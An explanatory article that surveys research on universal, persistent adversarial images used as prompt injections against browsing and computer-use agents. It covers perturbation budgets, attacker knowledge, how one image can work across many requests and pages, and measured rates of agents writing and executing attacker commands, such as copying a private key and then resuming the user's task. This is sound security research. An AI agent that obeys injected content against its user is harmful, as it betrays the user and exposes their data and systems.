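# Universal adversarial images as lasting prompt injections against browsing agents

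## How does a browsing agent read a page, and what is an adversarial image?

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. People use these agents to search, shop, fill in forms and manage accounts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser as a commercial product with a built-in agent, and Browser-Use and UI-TARS as open-source systems. Many browsing agents rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action.

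Much of what a browsing agent reads comes from strangers, including sellers' product photos, advertisers' banners and users' profile pictures. Security researchers have therefore asked whether a stranger can place something on a page that diverts the agent from its user's task. It could be a written instruction or an adversarial image, which is a picture whose pixels someone has altered by calculation to make a model misread it, often in ways a person would not notice. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation, so the picture is also known as a perturbed image. Such an image would be most dangerous if it were both universal, meaning that it worked across many requests and pages without recalculation, and persistent, meaning that it stayed where its maker had posted it and could affect every agent that viewed it later.

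### One step on a shop page

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a wool rug for less than $200, and the agent reaches a page of search results. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, divide what happens next into four stages.

1. The agent's software captures a screenshot and lists the elements that it could act on, such as the search box and each product card. Every element gets a label, for instance a number.
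2. The model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list. It writes a reply in ordinary language, perhaps that the next action is "Click [21]" because item 21 matches the request.
3. An ordinary program searches this reply for a command in the expected format. It keeps "Click [21]" and discards the explanation.
4. The software looks up which element carries the number 21 and makes the browser click on it.

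The page then changes, the agent captures it again, and the loop repeats until the agent completes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

The model acts on the browser only through other software. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for one such system, explains that the developer's application receives the model's requests, turns them into mouse and keyboard input and sends back the results. An attacker who wants a particular click therefore has to change the few characters that the software extracts from the model's reply so that they identify the right element. An element's number can change between renderings of the page, so 21 may identify a rug for one visitor and a lamp for the next if the shop sorts its results differently. As Han and colleagues point out, an image that always produced the same command would often miss the attacker's target.

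An agent can also click on the wrong thing when nothing has deceived the model. The model may take several seconds to choose an action, and a late-loading advertisement can move under the cursor while it does. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents and found that this weakness was widespread. A wrong click is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the same agent clicked on something else when the same page contained the unaltered image.

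### Agents that receive pixels and agents that receive elements

Some agents get nothing but the picture of the screen. The agent in Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, is of this type, and its behaviour fits in one line:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *s*ₜ, *H*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *s*ₜ is the resized screenshot at step *t*, *H*ₜ is the list of the agent's earlier actions, and *f* is the model. The output *a*ₜ is an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The tool in Anthropic's documentation also uses only screenshots and coordinates, but it operates a whole desktop. OpenAI offers developers a similar loop, in which the model returns clicks and keystrokes and the developer's application executes them. OpenAI now recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the browser, but the model still uses screenshots to help decide what to do next.

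Other agents receive the page's elements as well. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page originally designed for assistive software such as screen readers. In the documentation's example, the outline includes a link named "Getting started" with the tag "ref_2", and the model can use that tag to click the link without finding it in a screenshot. When the outline doesn't help, as with embedded video or an interface that the page draws as a single graphic, the model uses screenshots and coordinates instead. Anthropic advises developers to have the model read the outline first and use screenshots where layout or images matter. A product photo may therefore reach the model as pixels at one step but not at another.

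A third design gives the model the text outline and no pictures. The browser-automation project Playwright has a connector that lets a language model work this way, without a vision model. Perturbed pixels cannot enter the outline, but the connector also includes a screenshot command.

Academic tests mostly present pages to agents in a few standard formats. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a test environment that later studies have reused, offered the page's code, the accessibility tree, the plain screenshot, and a screenshot with a numbered mark on each element. *ANGLER* (2026) supports three formats derived from *VisualWebArena* and used the tree and the screenshot together in all its reported experiments. Its agents could take ten types of action and could not leave the website of the current task. A commercial agent that can open any address has a much wider range, so such a test can show that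 an agent makes a bad choice on a site but provides little evidence of where that choice could lead.

A screenshot-based agent is any agent that reads the screen as an image, whether or not it also receives the page's code. The code gives the model a list of elements it can click, but Han and colleagues argue that this list often does not settle which one to choose, so it may not protect the agent. On a page with twenty similar product cards, the model still relies on the screenshot to help work out which one the user wants.

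### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants content in material that an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter's software asks a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has successfully instructed it without having access to the recruiter's software.

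Older software can prevent this kind of confusion. In a database attack known as SQL injection, someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can stop the database from running it by sending their own command separately from the data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because all they do with their input is predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also describes this gap, noting that the model receives the user's instructions and outside data as a single sequence of tokens and processes both with the same layers.

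Developers do label the parts of that sequence, using tags to mark one stretch as coming from the user and another as the output of a tool, such as a fetched web page. Training teaches the model to give the tool's output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user's request but was tagged as tool output. For one model, the style of the text had more influence than the tag, and the classifier gave the text an 88% probability of being the user's and only 9% of being a tool's.

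Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. So the boundary between material to read and orders to follow is a learned tendency that the wording of a page can override. OpenAI tells developers that text on a screen cannot grant permission, which is a rule for them to enforce in their own software as well as in the model's instructions.

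These experiments concern written text, so they apply only partly to pictures. A picture may contain legible words, and Anthropic warns that instructions in images, like those on web pages, might override the user's. But a perturbed image does not need words. It can affect how the model interprets the pixels, either by making a particular command more likely or by making one product look like the best match for the request, which leaves no order for the model to recognise and refuse.

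### The perturbation budget

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs that remain similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. Images are well suited to this because their pixel values can be changed in very small steps. Someone with access to the model's internals can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of a given output, and many tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

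"Similar to the original" needs a number, and the usual one is the perturbation budget. A digital picture stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget ε is the most that any of these values may change:

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every value *i*

where *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one. At a budget of 16/255, a value of 120 may move anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, where the scale ends. Halving the budget to 8/255 narrows the range around 120 to 112–128, and doubling it to 32/255 widens it to 88–152.

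A slightly larger budget can make the attack succeed much more often. On shopping tasks with five models, Han and colleagues got the agent to click on the attacker's item in 73.2% of cases at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. They had full access to the models when they made the images, so these figures apply to a strong attacker.

The budget is only a rough guide to what a person would notice. It limits how far each value moves, but the attacker may change every pixel in the picture, and a shift of 16 steps that is invisible in the weave of a rug may show on a plain white background. The budget also doesn't limit how much of the screen the attacker may alter, so two studies that both use 16/255 can give the attacker very different powers. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the web page and can perturb it almost from edge to edge, while the attacker in the shopping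 tests controls one picture among many.

The pixels in an image file can also change before they reach the model. Wang and colleagues note that a computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor before a screenshot records them, so the same page yields different screenshots on different machines. The agent's software then usually resizes the screenshot to fit the model's input. Earlier attacks that altered the screenshot itself avoided this problem, but they unrealistically assumed that a stranger could tamper with a screenshot created on the user's own device.

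### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including the model's internals. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most query it and see the answers. NIST calls everything in between grey-box, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not the values it learned in training. Tests of a defence use a narrower grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

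White-box tests assume the attacker has the most access to the model, including its weights, and they are the most common starting point for perturbed images. According to NIST, these tests are useful because they show how a system performs in the worst case. Wang and colleagues add that this assumption is realistic for the many models whose weights anyone can download. To attack a commercial model with secret weights, an attacker would have to make the image on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial model.

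Han and colleagues let their attacker use the agent's code and the model's weights to prepare the image. Once the test begins, the attacker has only that fixed image. They cannot edit the page's code, add text, choose the user's request or know where on the page the image will appear. This is a white-box attack in which the attacker has very little control over the page. Of the two set-ups, it is much closer to a seller uploading a photo to someone else's shop.

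### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. That goal may be to make the model write certain words, make the browser carry out a certain click, or make the agent complete a whole task such as a purchase. An image can often achieve the first goal but rarely the second, because the software discards most of what the model writes and the label in the command may refer to a different element than the attacker intended. When Han and colleagues rescored two earlier image attacks by the click that the browser actually executed, neither averaged more than 17.4%. They had to adapt both attacks to this goal, which the original studies had not pursued, so the low scores don't refute the earlier results, but they do show that those results can't be used to measure control of the browser.

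The drop from clicks to finished tasks can be small. Han and colleagues' own images got an agent called SeeAct to click in 90.0% of 1,710 tasks, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Most of the drop came from pop-ups, login requirements and pages that failed to load.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, distinguish three levels of attack success. Diversion means that the agent lands on the attacker's page, engagement means that it interacts with that page, and compromise means that it does what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake login form. They note that one earlier set of tests with pop-ups counted clicks on the pop-up, while another used language models to judge whether the agent completed the malicious task. Both results are called attack success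 rate. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out that a detector can correctly report an injection in the input without showing that the injection influenced the agent.

The choice of test cases also affects the percentage. Han and colleagues included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the attack, and in which it had chosen something other than the attacker's item. Each success is therefore a clear change in the agent's choice caused by the image. Their 90.0% is a share of the runs in which the agent was working properly and the altered image was in view when it chose, which is a much smaller group than all the shopping tasks an agent might perform.

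## How could one image steer many different runs of an agent?

A seller who uploads a perturbed product photo cannot adjust it for each visitor. One shopper's agent may search for a cheap wool rug and find the photo at the top of the page, while another's may search for a washable rug and find it in the third row, beside different products. The same pixels have to divert both agents, and work in many other situations that the seller never saw. Researchers therefore look for a single change to the picture that works well on average over a sample of situations, then test it on situations outside the sample.

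### The definition

The idea is older than browsing agents. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, studied image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "banana". They called a change *v* universal if it met two conditions:

size(*v*) ≤ *ξ*

P(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *x* is a picture drawn at random from a collection, *k*(*x*) is the classifier's label for it, *ξ* is the largest change allowed, and *δ* is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. If *δ* is 0.1, adding the same *v* must change the label of at least nine pictures in ten.

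With an agent, the picture usually stays the same and everything around it varies. The attacker therefore wants one bounded change that keeps the expected error low over a distribution of contexts:

minimise E[*L*(*f*(*x* + *v*, *c*), goal)] over contexts *c*, with |*v*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*

A context *c* includes the user's request, the rest of the page and the agent's earlier actions. The model is *f*, and *L* is an error score that falls as the model's output gets closer to the attacker's goal. E is the average over contexts, and *ε* is the perturbation budget.

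How universal an image is therefore varies by degree and depends on which contexts go into the average. An image that works on nearly all shopping requests may do nothing when a user asks about delivery times, and an image with a good average may still fail every time on one kind of page.

### From image classifiers to agents

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of six classifiers, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 pictures not used to compute it. For one classifier with 1,000 categories, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures still changed over 30% of the labels. The researchers attributed this to the boundaries between categories running in similar directions around many different pictures, so the same small change can push many of them across a boundary.

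These perturbations covered the whole picture, and the attacker did not choose the new label. Someone posting on a web page controls only part of the screen and usually wants a particular result. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) came closer to that situation with a printed sticker designed to work on average over many scenes, positions, sizes and rotations. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence after they put the sticker on the table. They argued that a classifier has to give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick out the most prominent, and the sticker was more prominent to the classifier than any real object. The basic sticker was conspicuous to people too, although disguised versions kept much of the effect. They also pointed out that one person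 could make such a patch and share it online for others to print.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows that research on universal perturbations had spread beyond image classification by 2021. Models that answer in text were a new kind of target. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) perturbed pictures so that two open-source chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, produced the attacker's text when an innocent user asked about them. They gave individual examples without success rates and did not limit the size of the perturbation. They left universal perturbations, in the older sense of one change that works on any picture, to future work.

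In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how well one image worked across different requests. They tested images on 1,000 written requests that had not been used to create the images, and counted a success only if LLaVA's output matched the attacker's sentence exactly. The success rate was 99% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 94% at 4/255 and zero at 2/255.

Varying the image's position made the attack much harder. When the attacker controlled a square in a fixed place, with no limit on how much its pixels could change, a square covering 7% of the picture succeeded 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, the smallest one that worked covered 51% of the picture, and one covering a little over a quarter never worked. These results concern the output of one 2023 chatbot that had no browser, but they suggest that an image that works across many requests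 can still fail when its position changes.

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the older kind of universality. It computes a small set of perturbations for models that read several pictures at once. The attacker adds them to some of the pictures without knowing how many others the model will receive or in what order. They are meant to make the model answer incorrectly, for instance about which pictures contain a dog. Such an error might lead an agent comparing products to make a poor choice, but the attacker would not control which product it chose.

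### What can an image be universal across?

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, tested several kinds of universality separately, using agents that operate a Windows computer. Images made for one request and one screen often worked with other requests but never on other screens. A new screen changes both the pixels around the image and the list of elements that the agent's software supplies. Images made for twelve requests and twelve screens together worked on new requests and new screens as well.

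On those screens, desktop icons moved around but never covered the image, and other posts in the social media feed changed but the attacker's post always came first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, argue that real pages vary much more. When they searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, the same picture appeared in different places among different products and banners. In tests where both position and surroundings varied, earlier attacks had success rates near zero.

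Han and colleagues describe this variation in terms of slots, which are positions in a repeated template that any similar item could fill, such as the cells of a product grid. The attacker's image may appear in any slot, next to any competitors. Han and colleagues argue that the main difficulty on a web page is variation in which items appear together and where, whereas Brown's sticker had to withstand changes in angle and size.

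The user's equipment varies too. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *WebInject*, describes an attacker who prepares one perturbation for a set of likely requests, common monitors and invented action histories. A 24-inch iMac displays 4480 by 2520 pixels and a 15-inch MacBook Air 2880 by 1864, so the perturbation stays within the area that all the monitors show. The perturbation is universal across visitors to one page, but the attacker must calculate a new one for each page.

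An agent may also reach the image at any point in its task, and by then the model's input includes a record of the agent's earlier steps. Aichberger and colleagues tested this with an agent that took between one and ten steps to reach a social media site. Their images still worked, though less reliably than when the agent saw them at the start.

With vision-language models, universality across models has been the hardest kind to achieve. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. had called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they also worked on other classifiers. One perturbation changed more than half the labels on each of five classifiers it was not designed for. Bailey et al. and Aichberger et al. each made images that worked on several vision-language models at once, but each team's images failed on a model it had not used to make them.

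### Three routes from pixels to actions

The most direct way is to use the image to make the model write a command chosen by the attacker, which the agent's software then executes. Aichberger and colleagues did this with short programs, one of which opened a website of the attacker's choice. This method gives the attacker the widest range of outcomes, since the command can be anything the software accepts, but one wrong character may cause the software to reject it. Commands that work the same way on every page, such as opening a certain address, suit a universal image better than clicks at fixed coordinates, whose effect depends on what is at that spot.

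Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that outputs that depend on the context are harder to produce. Their largest moving square made the model write a fixed sentence in 99% of cases. When the output had to include the user's own words, as it would in an attack that steals private text, a square of the same size succeeded in only 36%.

A perturbed image can also steer an agent by changing how the image is described to it. Some agents use a second, usually smaller model, called a captioner, to describe each picture in words for the main model. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) perturbed product photos so that the captions contained text chosen by the attacker. The text could misstate a fact about the product, such as its colour or price, or push the agent towards a different goal, such as adding the item to the basket. The main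 model reads this text along with the rest of the page, so the image works much like a written injection.

The captioner handles each picture separately, so neighbouring products cannot affect the caption. Captioners also often have public weights, even when the main model's weights are secret. But an attack through the captioner is possible only if the agent has one. When Wu and colleagues attacked agents that relied on the screenshot alone, the photo made up less than 5% of the pixels and the attack succeeded much less often.

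In the third route, the image draws the model's choice to one item. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) study an agent that picks one product from a grid of five. The attacker can alter one product's photo, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, but does not know where it will appear or which products it will compete with. Because the correct click depends on the photo's position, they target the model's attention instead, which is the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Their perturbation shifts most of the model's attention to the screenshot onto the attacker's photo, so the other products have little influence on the decision. The agent chose the attacker's product far more often than the one time in five expected by chance.

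Zhang and colleagues had also found that attention was concentrated on the image in a successful attack and spread across the screen in an unsuccessful one. That is only a correlation. Seip and Hein's experiment is better evidence of a causal link, because they changed the attention deliberately and the choices changed with it. Han and colleagues' attack is also designed to influence what the agent selects, since it succeeds when the agent clicks on the attacker's item, whatever its label on that page.

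Steering the agent toward one item gives the attacker less power than writing a command. It can win a sale or a booking, but only if the user's task involves choosing between items. The user might also have wanted the resulting action, so a purchase alone doesn't reveal the attack.

### What the attacker is assumed to control

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers into website owners and ordinary users who can post content. It counts someone who has broken into a site as an owner, because the intruder gains the same powers. An owner can change any pixel on the page, while a user can change only what they post. The studies also differ in how far they tested each carrier, the thing that brings the image to the agent.

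| Carrier | Who could supply it | What the attacker does not control | How far the studies went |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product photo | A seller | The request, the photo's position, the competing products | Wu and colleagues, Seip and Hein and Han and colleagues tested it |
| Social media post | Anyone with an account | The request, the other posts | Aichberger and colleagues tested it at the top of a feed, where it filled about 12% of the screen |
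| Desktop wallpaper | Anyone whose picture the user installs | The request, the arrangement of icons | Aichberger and colleagues tested it, with the perturbation covering about a seventh of the screen |
| Advertisement | An advertiser | The request, the page around the advertisement | Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Aichberger and colleagues and Ishmam and colleagues name it but did not test it on an agent |
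| Document | A sender, such as a job applicant | The request, the reader's software | Bagdasaryan and colleagues name a photo in a CV and Aichberger and colleagues name PDFs, but neither tested them on an agent |
| Whole web page | The site's owner or an intruder | The request, the monitor, the agent's real history | Wang and colleagues tested it |

The product photo is the most realistic carrier for an attack on a shopping agent, because marketplaces invite strangers to upload photos. It also limits the attacker the most. In most of the tests in the table, the attacker had white-box access to at least the captioner. Wu and colleagues also tried images made using other models, with less success.

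An advertisement could appear on many sites at once, and Aichberger and colleagues note that advertisers can target the people most likely to use agents. Without tests, it is unclear how well a perturbation would work in an advertisement.

### Persistence and the conditions for harm

A posted image persists because the website stores the file and sends it to everyone who opens the page. The attacker does nothing more after posting it. In the chatbot attacks of 2023, the victim had to give the image to the model. A screenshot-based agent routinely captures whatever is on the screen, so the user may never notice the image.

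An injection can also persist within a single conversation. In some of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, the image made the chatbot write an instruction in its first reply, and the chatbot followed that instruction in later replies because its earlier replies were part of its input. That effect ends with the conversation, whereas a new agent can load the same photo from a shop page every day.

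Aichberger and colleagues argue that even rare successes would matter if agents had hundreds of millions of users, because a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is right, but the rate is hypothetical. It would have to be calculated over all users, including those whose agents never came across the image, and their experiments did not measure how often agents would come across it.

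Harm requires five things to happen, and the overall probability is the product of their probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(stays up) × P(seen) × P(survives processing) × P(suits the model) × P(action executed)

If each step in this chain had a probability of 80%, harm would follow in only about 33% of cases. Published success rates usually cover only the later steps.

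- **The image stays up.** The site must keep it, and nobody who notices something odd may get it removed. Researchers put the image in place themselves, so their tests do not show how long a real site would leave it there.
- **The agent sees it.** The agent has to open the right page, scroll far enough and receive the picture as pixels. Wu and colleagues started each test on the page with the image, because a success rate would mean little if the agent never encountered it.
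- **The perturbation survives processing.** The website may compress or resize the upload, and the agent's software may resize the screenshot. In their test of later steps, Aichberger and colleagues added the image directly to screenshots, which bypassed any processing by the website.
- **The image suits the model.** The agent must use a model on which the perturbation works, which usually means one that the attacker prepared for or a close relative.
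- **The agent executes the action.** The model's output has to pass through the rest of the agent's software and still do what the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues illustrate the losses with a hypothetical agent whose captions carry the attacker's message in 80% of runs. If the main model follows those captions half the time, at most 40% of runs can end in the attacker's favour.

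## How often have perturbed images taken over an agent's commands in tests?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often a perturbed image makes an agent issue the attacker's chosen command. In their main tests, the model usually wrote the command, often in more than 90% of cases. However, the attackers had full access to the model. Only one study checked whether the command then changed anything on the computer, and found that it did in about one case in five.

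The 2025 studies are *WebInject* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the Windows study. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures confined to spaces such as advertisement slots, and *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks through to their effects on the computer.

### How often did the model write the command?

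In the Windows tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the agent's software draws numbered boxes around the buttons, icons and text it detects on the screen, and lists them in words. An open model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, receives the marked screenshot, the list and the user's request, and outputs a short program for the software to run. The researchers chose two harmful programs for the attacker. One fills up the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website, which could get someone fired.

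An attack counted as a success only if the model's output matched the attacker's program exactly. The agent's software runs any program it finds in the reply, so an exact match should cause the intended harm, but the success rates do not include a check of what happened to the computer.

The rates also depend on how randomly the model chooses its tokens. The model gives every possible next token a probability. At a "temperature" setting of 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities. With random draws, a longer command is less likely to come out intact. The two programs were 33 and 52 tokens long. If each token had a 99% chance of being the one the attacker wanted, the shorter program would appear in full about 72% of the time and the longer one about 59%.

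The researchers first made four images, each for a single request on a single screen. Each image worked every time on the request and screen it was made for. With 12 new requests on the same screen, success rates ranged from 57% to 100% at temperature 0 and from 31% to 66% at temperature 1. On 12 new screens, none of the images worked at either temperature.

They then made four more images, calculating each one to work across 12 requests and 12 screens, and tested them on all 144 pairings of 12 other requests with 12 other screens. At temperature 0, every image worked on every pairing. At temperature 1, the success rates were 89% and 90% for the two desktop wallpapers and 75% and 84% for the two social media posts. The images succeeded even though the model was also reading between 3,900 and 6,200 tokens of text, including the user's real request.

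These results are strong, but they come from only nine images tested under favourable conditions. The attacker's post always came first in the feed, which an ordinary user cannot guarantee in other people's feeds. The researchers replaced any picture that the software's numbered boxes overlapped. The perturbation budget was 25/255, while Wang and colleagues treat 16/255 as the usual upper limit for a change that people won't notice. Aichberger and colleagues also describe an image that would spread like a computer worm by making agents share the post containing it, but they did not test one.

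Their ninth image targeted three related Llama models at once. On new requests and screens, it worked every time at temperature 0 and in 93% to 96% of cases at temperature 1. It never worked on a fourth model, which the researchers had not targeted.

Wang and colleagues obtained similarly high rates for an attacker who controls the whole page. They tested 212 real web pages and 500 pages written by a language model, covering blogs, shops, education, healthcare and personal portfolios. A language model also wrote ten plausible user requests for each page. The attacker usually wanted a click at one point, which the researchers chose at random. Averaged over all the sets of pages, the five open models output exactly that click in 96.3% to 97.5% of cases. The averages were slightly lower on the real pages (92.9% to 97.5%) than on the artificial ones (98.2% to 99.9%). On one model, the researchers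 also tried other actions, such as typing text, scrolling and declaring the task finished, and these worked about as often.

A randomly chosen point may well be blank space, so these scores measure control of the model's output rather than harm to a user. They also provide little evidence of universality across requests, because Wang and colleagues calculated each perturbation for one page, one request and one action. When they reworded the requests without changing the meaning, the averages were still between 87% and 96%. This test covers users who phrase the same request differently, but not users who want something else from the page.

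### Why did perturbations made on screenshots fail on web pages?

Wang and colleagues also tried the approach of earlier studies, including the one by Aichberger and colleagues. They calculated perturbations on a screenshot and then placed them on the web page. The success rate was zero for all five models on all ten sets of pages.

They attribute this to colour conversion, the adjustment a computer makes to suit its monitor before a screenshot records the page. The computer bases this adjustment on a colour profile, a file that describes how a particular type of monitor displays colour.

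Suppose an attacker calculates that a pixel in the screenshot should have the value 126 instead of 120. The attacker puts 126 on the page, but the computer converts it to 131 before the model receives it. A shift like this hardly matters for an ordinary photograph, because its shapes and objects remain recognisable. But a perturbation depends on small differences in pixel values, so shifts across the whole page can ruin it.

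Wang and colleagues allowed for the colour conversion when they calculated their perturbations. Code on the page then applied the perturbation whenever a browser loaded the page. Their attacker therefore needs control of the page's code, which a seller who uploads a photo doesn't have. They acknowledge that an attacker may not have this control on a highly trusted site such as Amazon. Their main results are for a single type of monitor. When they prepared perturbations for several types at once, the success rate fell slightly, because the perturbation had to fit the area that all the monitors showed.

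The zero comes from one team's adaptation of other people's methods, so it does not prove that an image prepared on screenshots will always fail on a web page. Liu and colleagues put images prepared on screenshots into web pages, and when agents viewed the pages in a working browser, the models still wrote the attacker's command in most cases. These agents ran in virtual machines, which are simulated computers and may handle colour differently from a laptop with its own monitor. The study did not examine colour conversion, so it's unclear how often it would protect an ordinary user.

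### From the command to a real effect

Liu and colleagues used two web pages they controlled. One was a project page of the kind programmers publish on GitHub, and the other was a copy of a page from CSDN, a Chinese site for technical blogs. Each contained one perturbed image of 700 by 500 pixels. The agents viewed the page while doing a harmless task, such as recording which version of Python the computer had.

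The attacker had 15 possible goals, including copying the user's private key (a secret file that gives access to other computers), altering a settings file and stopping a security service. Fifteen goals, two pages and four harmless tasks make 120 cases, and the researchers ran each case once on each of five models. They scored all 600 runs at three points:

- **Text:** the model's output contains the attacker's full command. This happened in 507 runs, or 84.5%.
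- **Action:** the agent's software turns the output into the intended action, which means opening a terminal (a window for typed commands) and entering the command in the right format. This happened in 282 runs, or 47.0%.
- **Effect:** the final state of the computer shows the change that the attacker wanted, such as a copy of the key in a certain folder. This happened in 122 runs, or 20.3%.

One passage in *AgentHijack* describes the text score as an offline measure, but its formal definition and the count of 507 both refer to the live runs. All three scores therefore cover the same 600 cases, and the overall rate breaks down as follows:

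P(effect) = P(text) × P(action, given text) × P(effect, given action)

= 507/600 × 282/507 × 122/282

≈ 0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 ≈ 0.203

About 24% of the commands that the models wrote changed the computer as the attacker wanted. Just over half of the commands became actions, and fewer than half of those actions had the intended effect. Counting every written command as a success would have given a success rate about four times as high.

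The losses varied greatly between models:

| Model | Text | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks. Without it, the overall success rate would be 11.5%. UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command in every run, but the attacker never got the intended effect, so it appears to be either the most vulnerable or the safest of the five models, depending on which outcome is scored.

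Most of the failures Liu and colleagues describe look like clumsiness. Aguvis often surrounded the command with explanations or wrote only fragments of it. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. UI-TARS clicked on the wrong things or repeated the same step, and some agents typed the command into the wrong window. The Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task. None of this suggests that the agents recognised an attack, so the low rate of real effects is weak evidence of safety. A more competent agent might execute more of the commands it writes, although it might also be harder to mislead. We can't tell from this study, because the largest model tested had only nine billion parameters.

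Some features of the test favoured the attacker. The researchers had access to each model's weights and prepared separate images for each model. All four harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, which was the first step in every attack. An agent that is shopping online has no reason to do this, and an agent limited to a browser doesn't have access to a terminal.

When an attack worked, the user could easily have missed it. In one run, the agent saw the page, opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command and copied the target file. It then went back to the software installation the user had asked for.

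### Can a picture in an advertisement slot do the same?

In *MIRAGE*, Dai and colleagues let their attacker control much less of the page than Wang and colleagues did. (*MIRAGE* is a different study from WebMirage, the attack by Han and colleagues that changes which item an agent picks.) The site is trustworthy and its code is untouched, but a merchant or advertiser supplies the picture in a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screen.

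The researchers took 163 tasks from a public collection of web tasks, covering 137 websites, and replaced one such region in a saved screenshot for each task. The attacker wanted the agent to take an action that would benefit a dishonest advertiser. In one example, the user asks the agent to add a TV series to a watchlist, and the attacker wants it to click a button in an advertisement instead.

Most of the tests used SeeAct, an agent that chooses an action in two stages. The model first describes the next step in words. It then also reads the page's code and names the exact element to act on. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran *WebInject* on the same tasks, rebuilding the attack themselves because they could not obtain the original code.

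| Model used in SeeAct | *MIRAGE*: description | *MIRAGE*: element | Rebuilt *WebInject*: description | Rebuilt *WebInject*: element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% | 59.5% | 41.7% |

A description counted as a success if it was close enough in meaning to the attacker's sentence, or if it named the right action and element. The element score required an exact match on both the action and the element. With Phi-4, the rebuilt *WebInject* succeeded in 81.6% of cases by the first measure but 17.2% by the second, a drop similar to those in *AgentHijack*. Dai and colleagues also tested their own images on OpenClaw, an agent that chooses its action in a single stage, and succeeded in 98.5% of cases.

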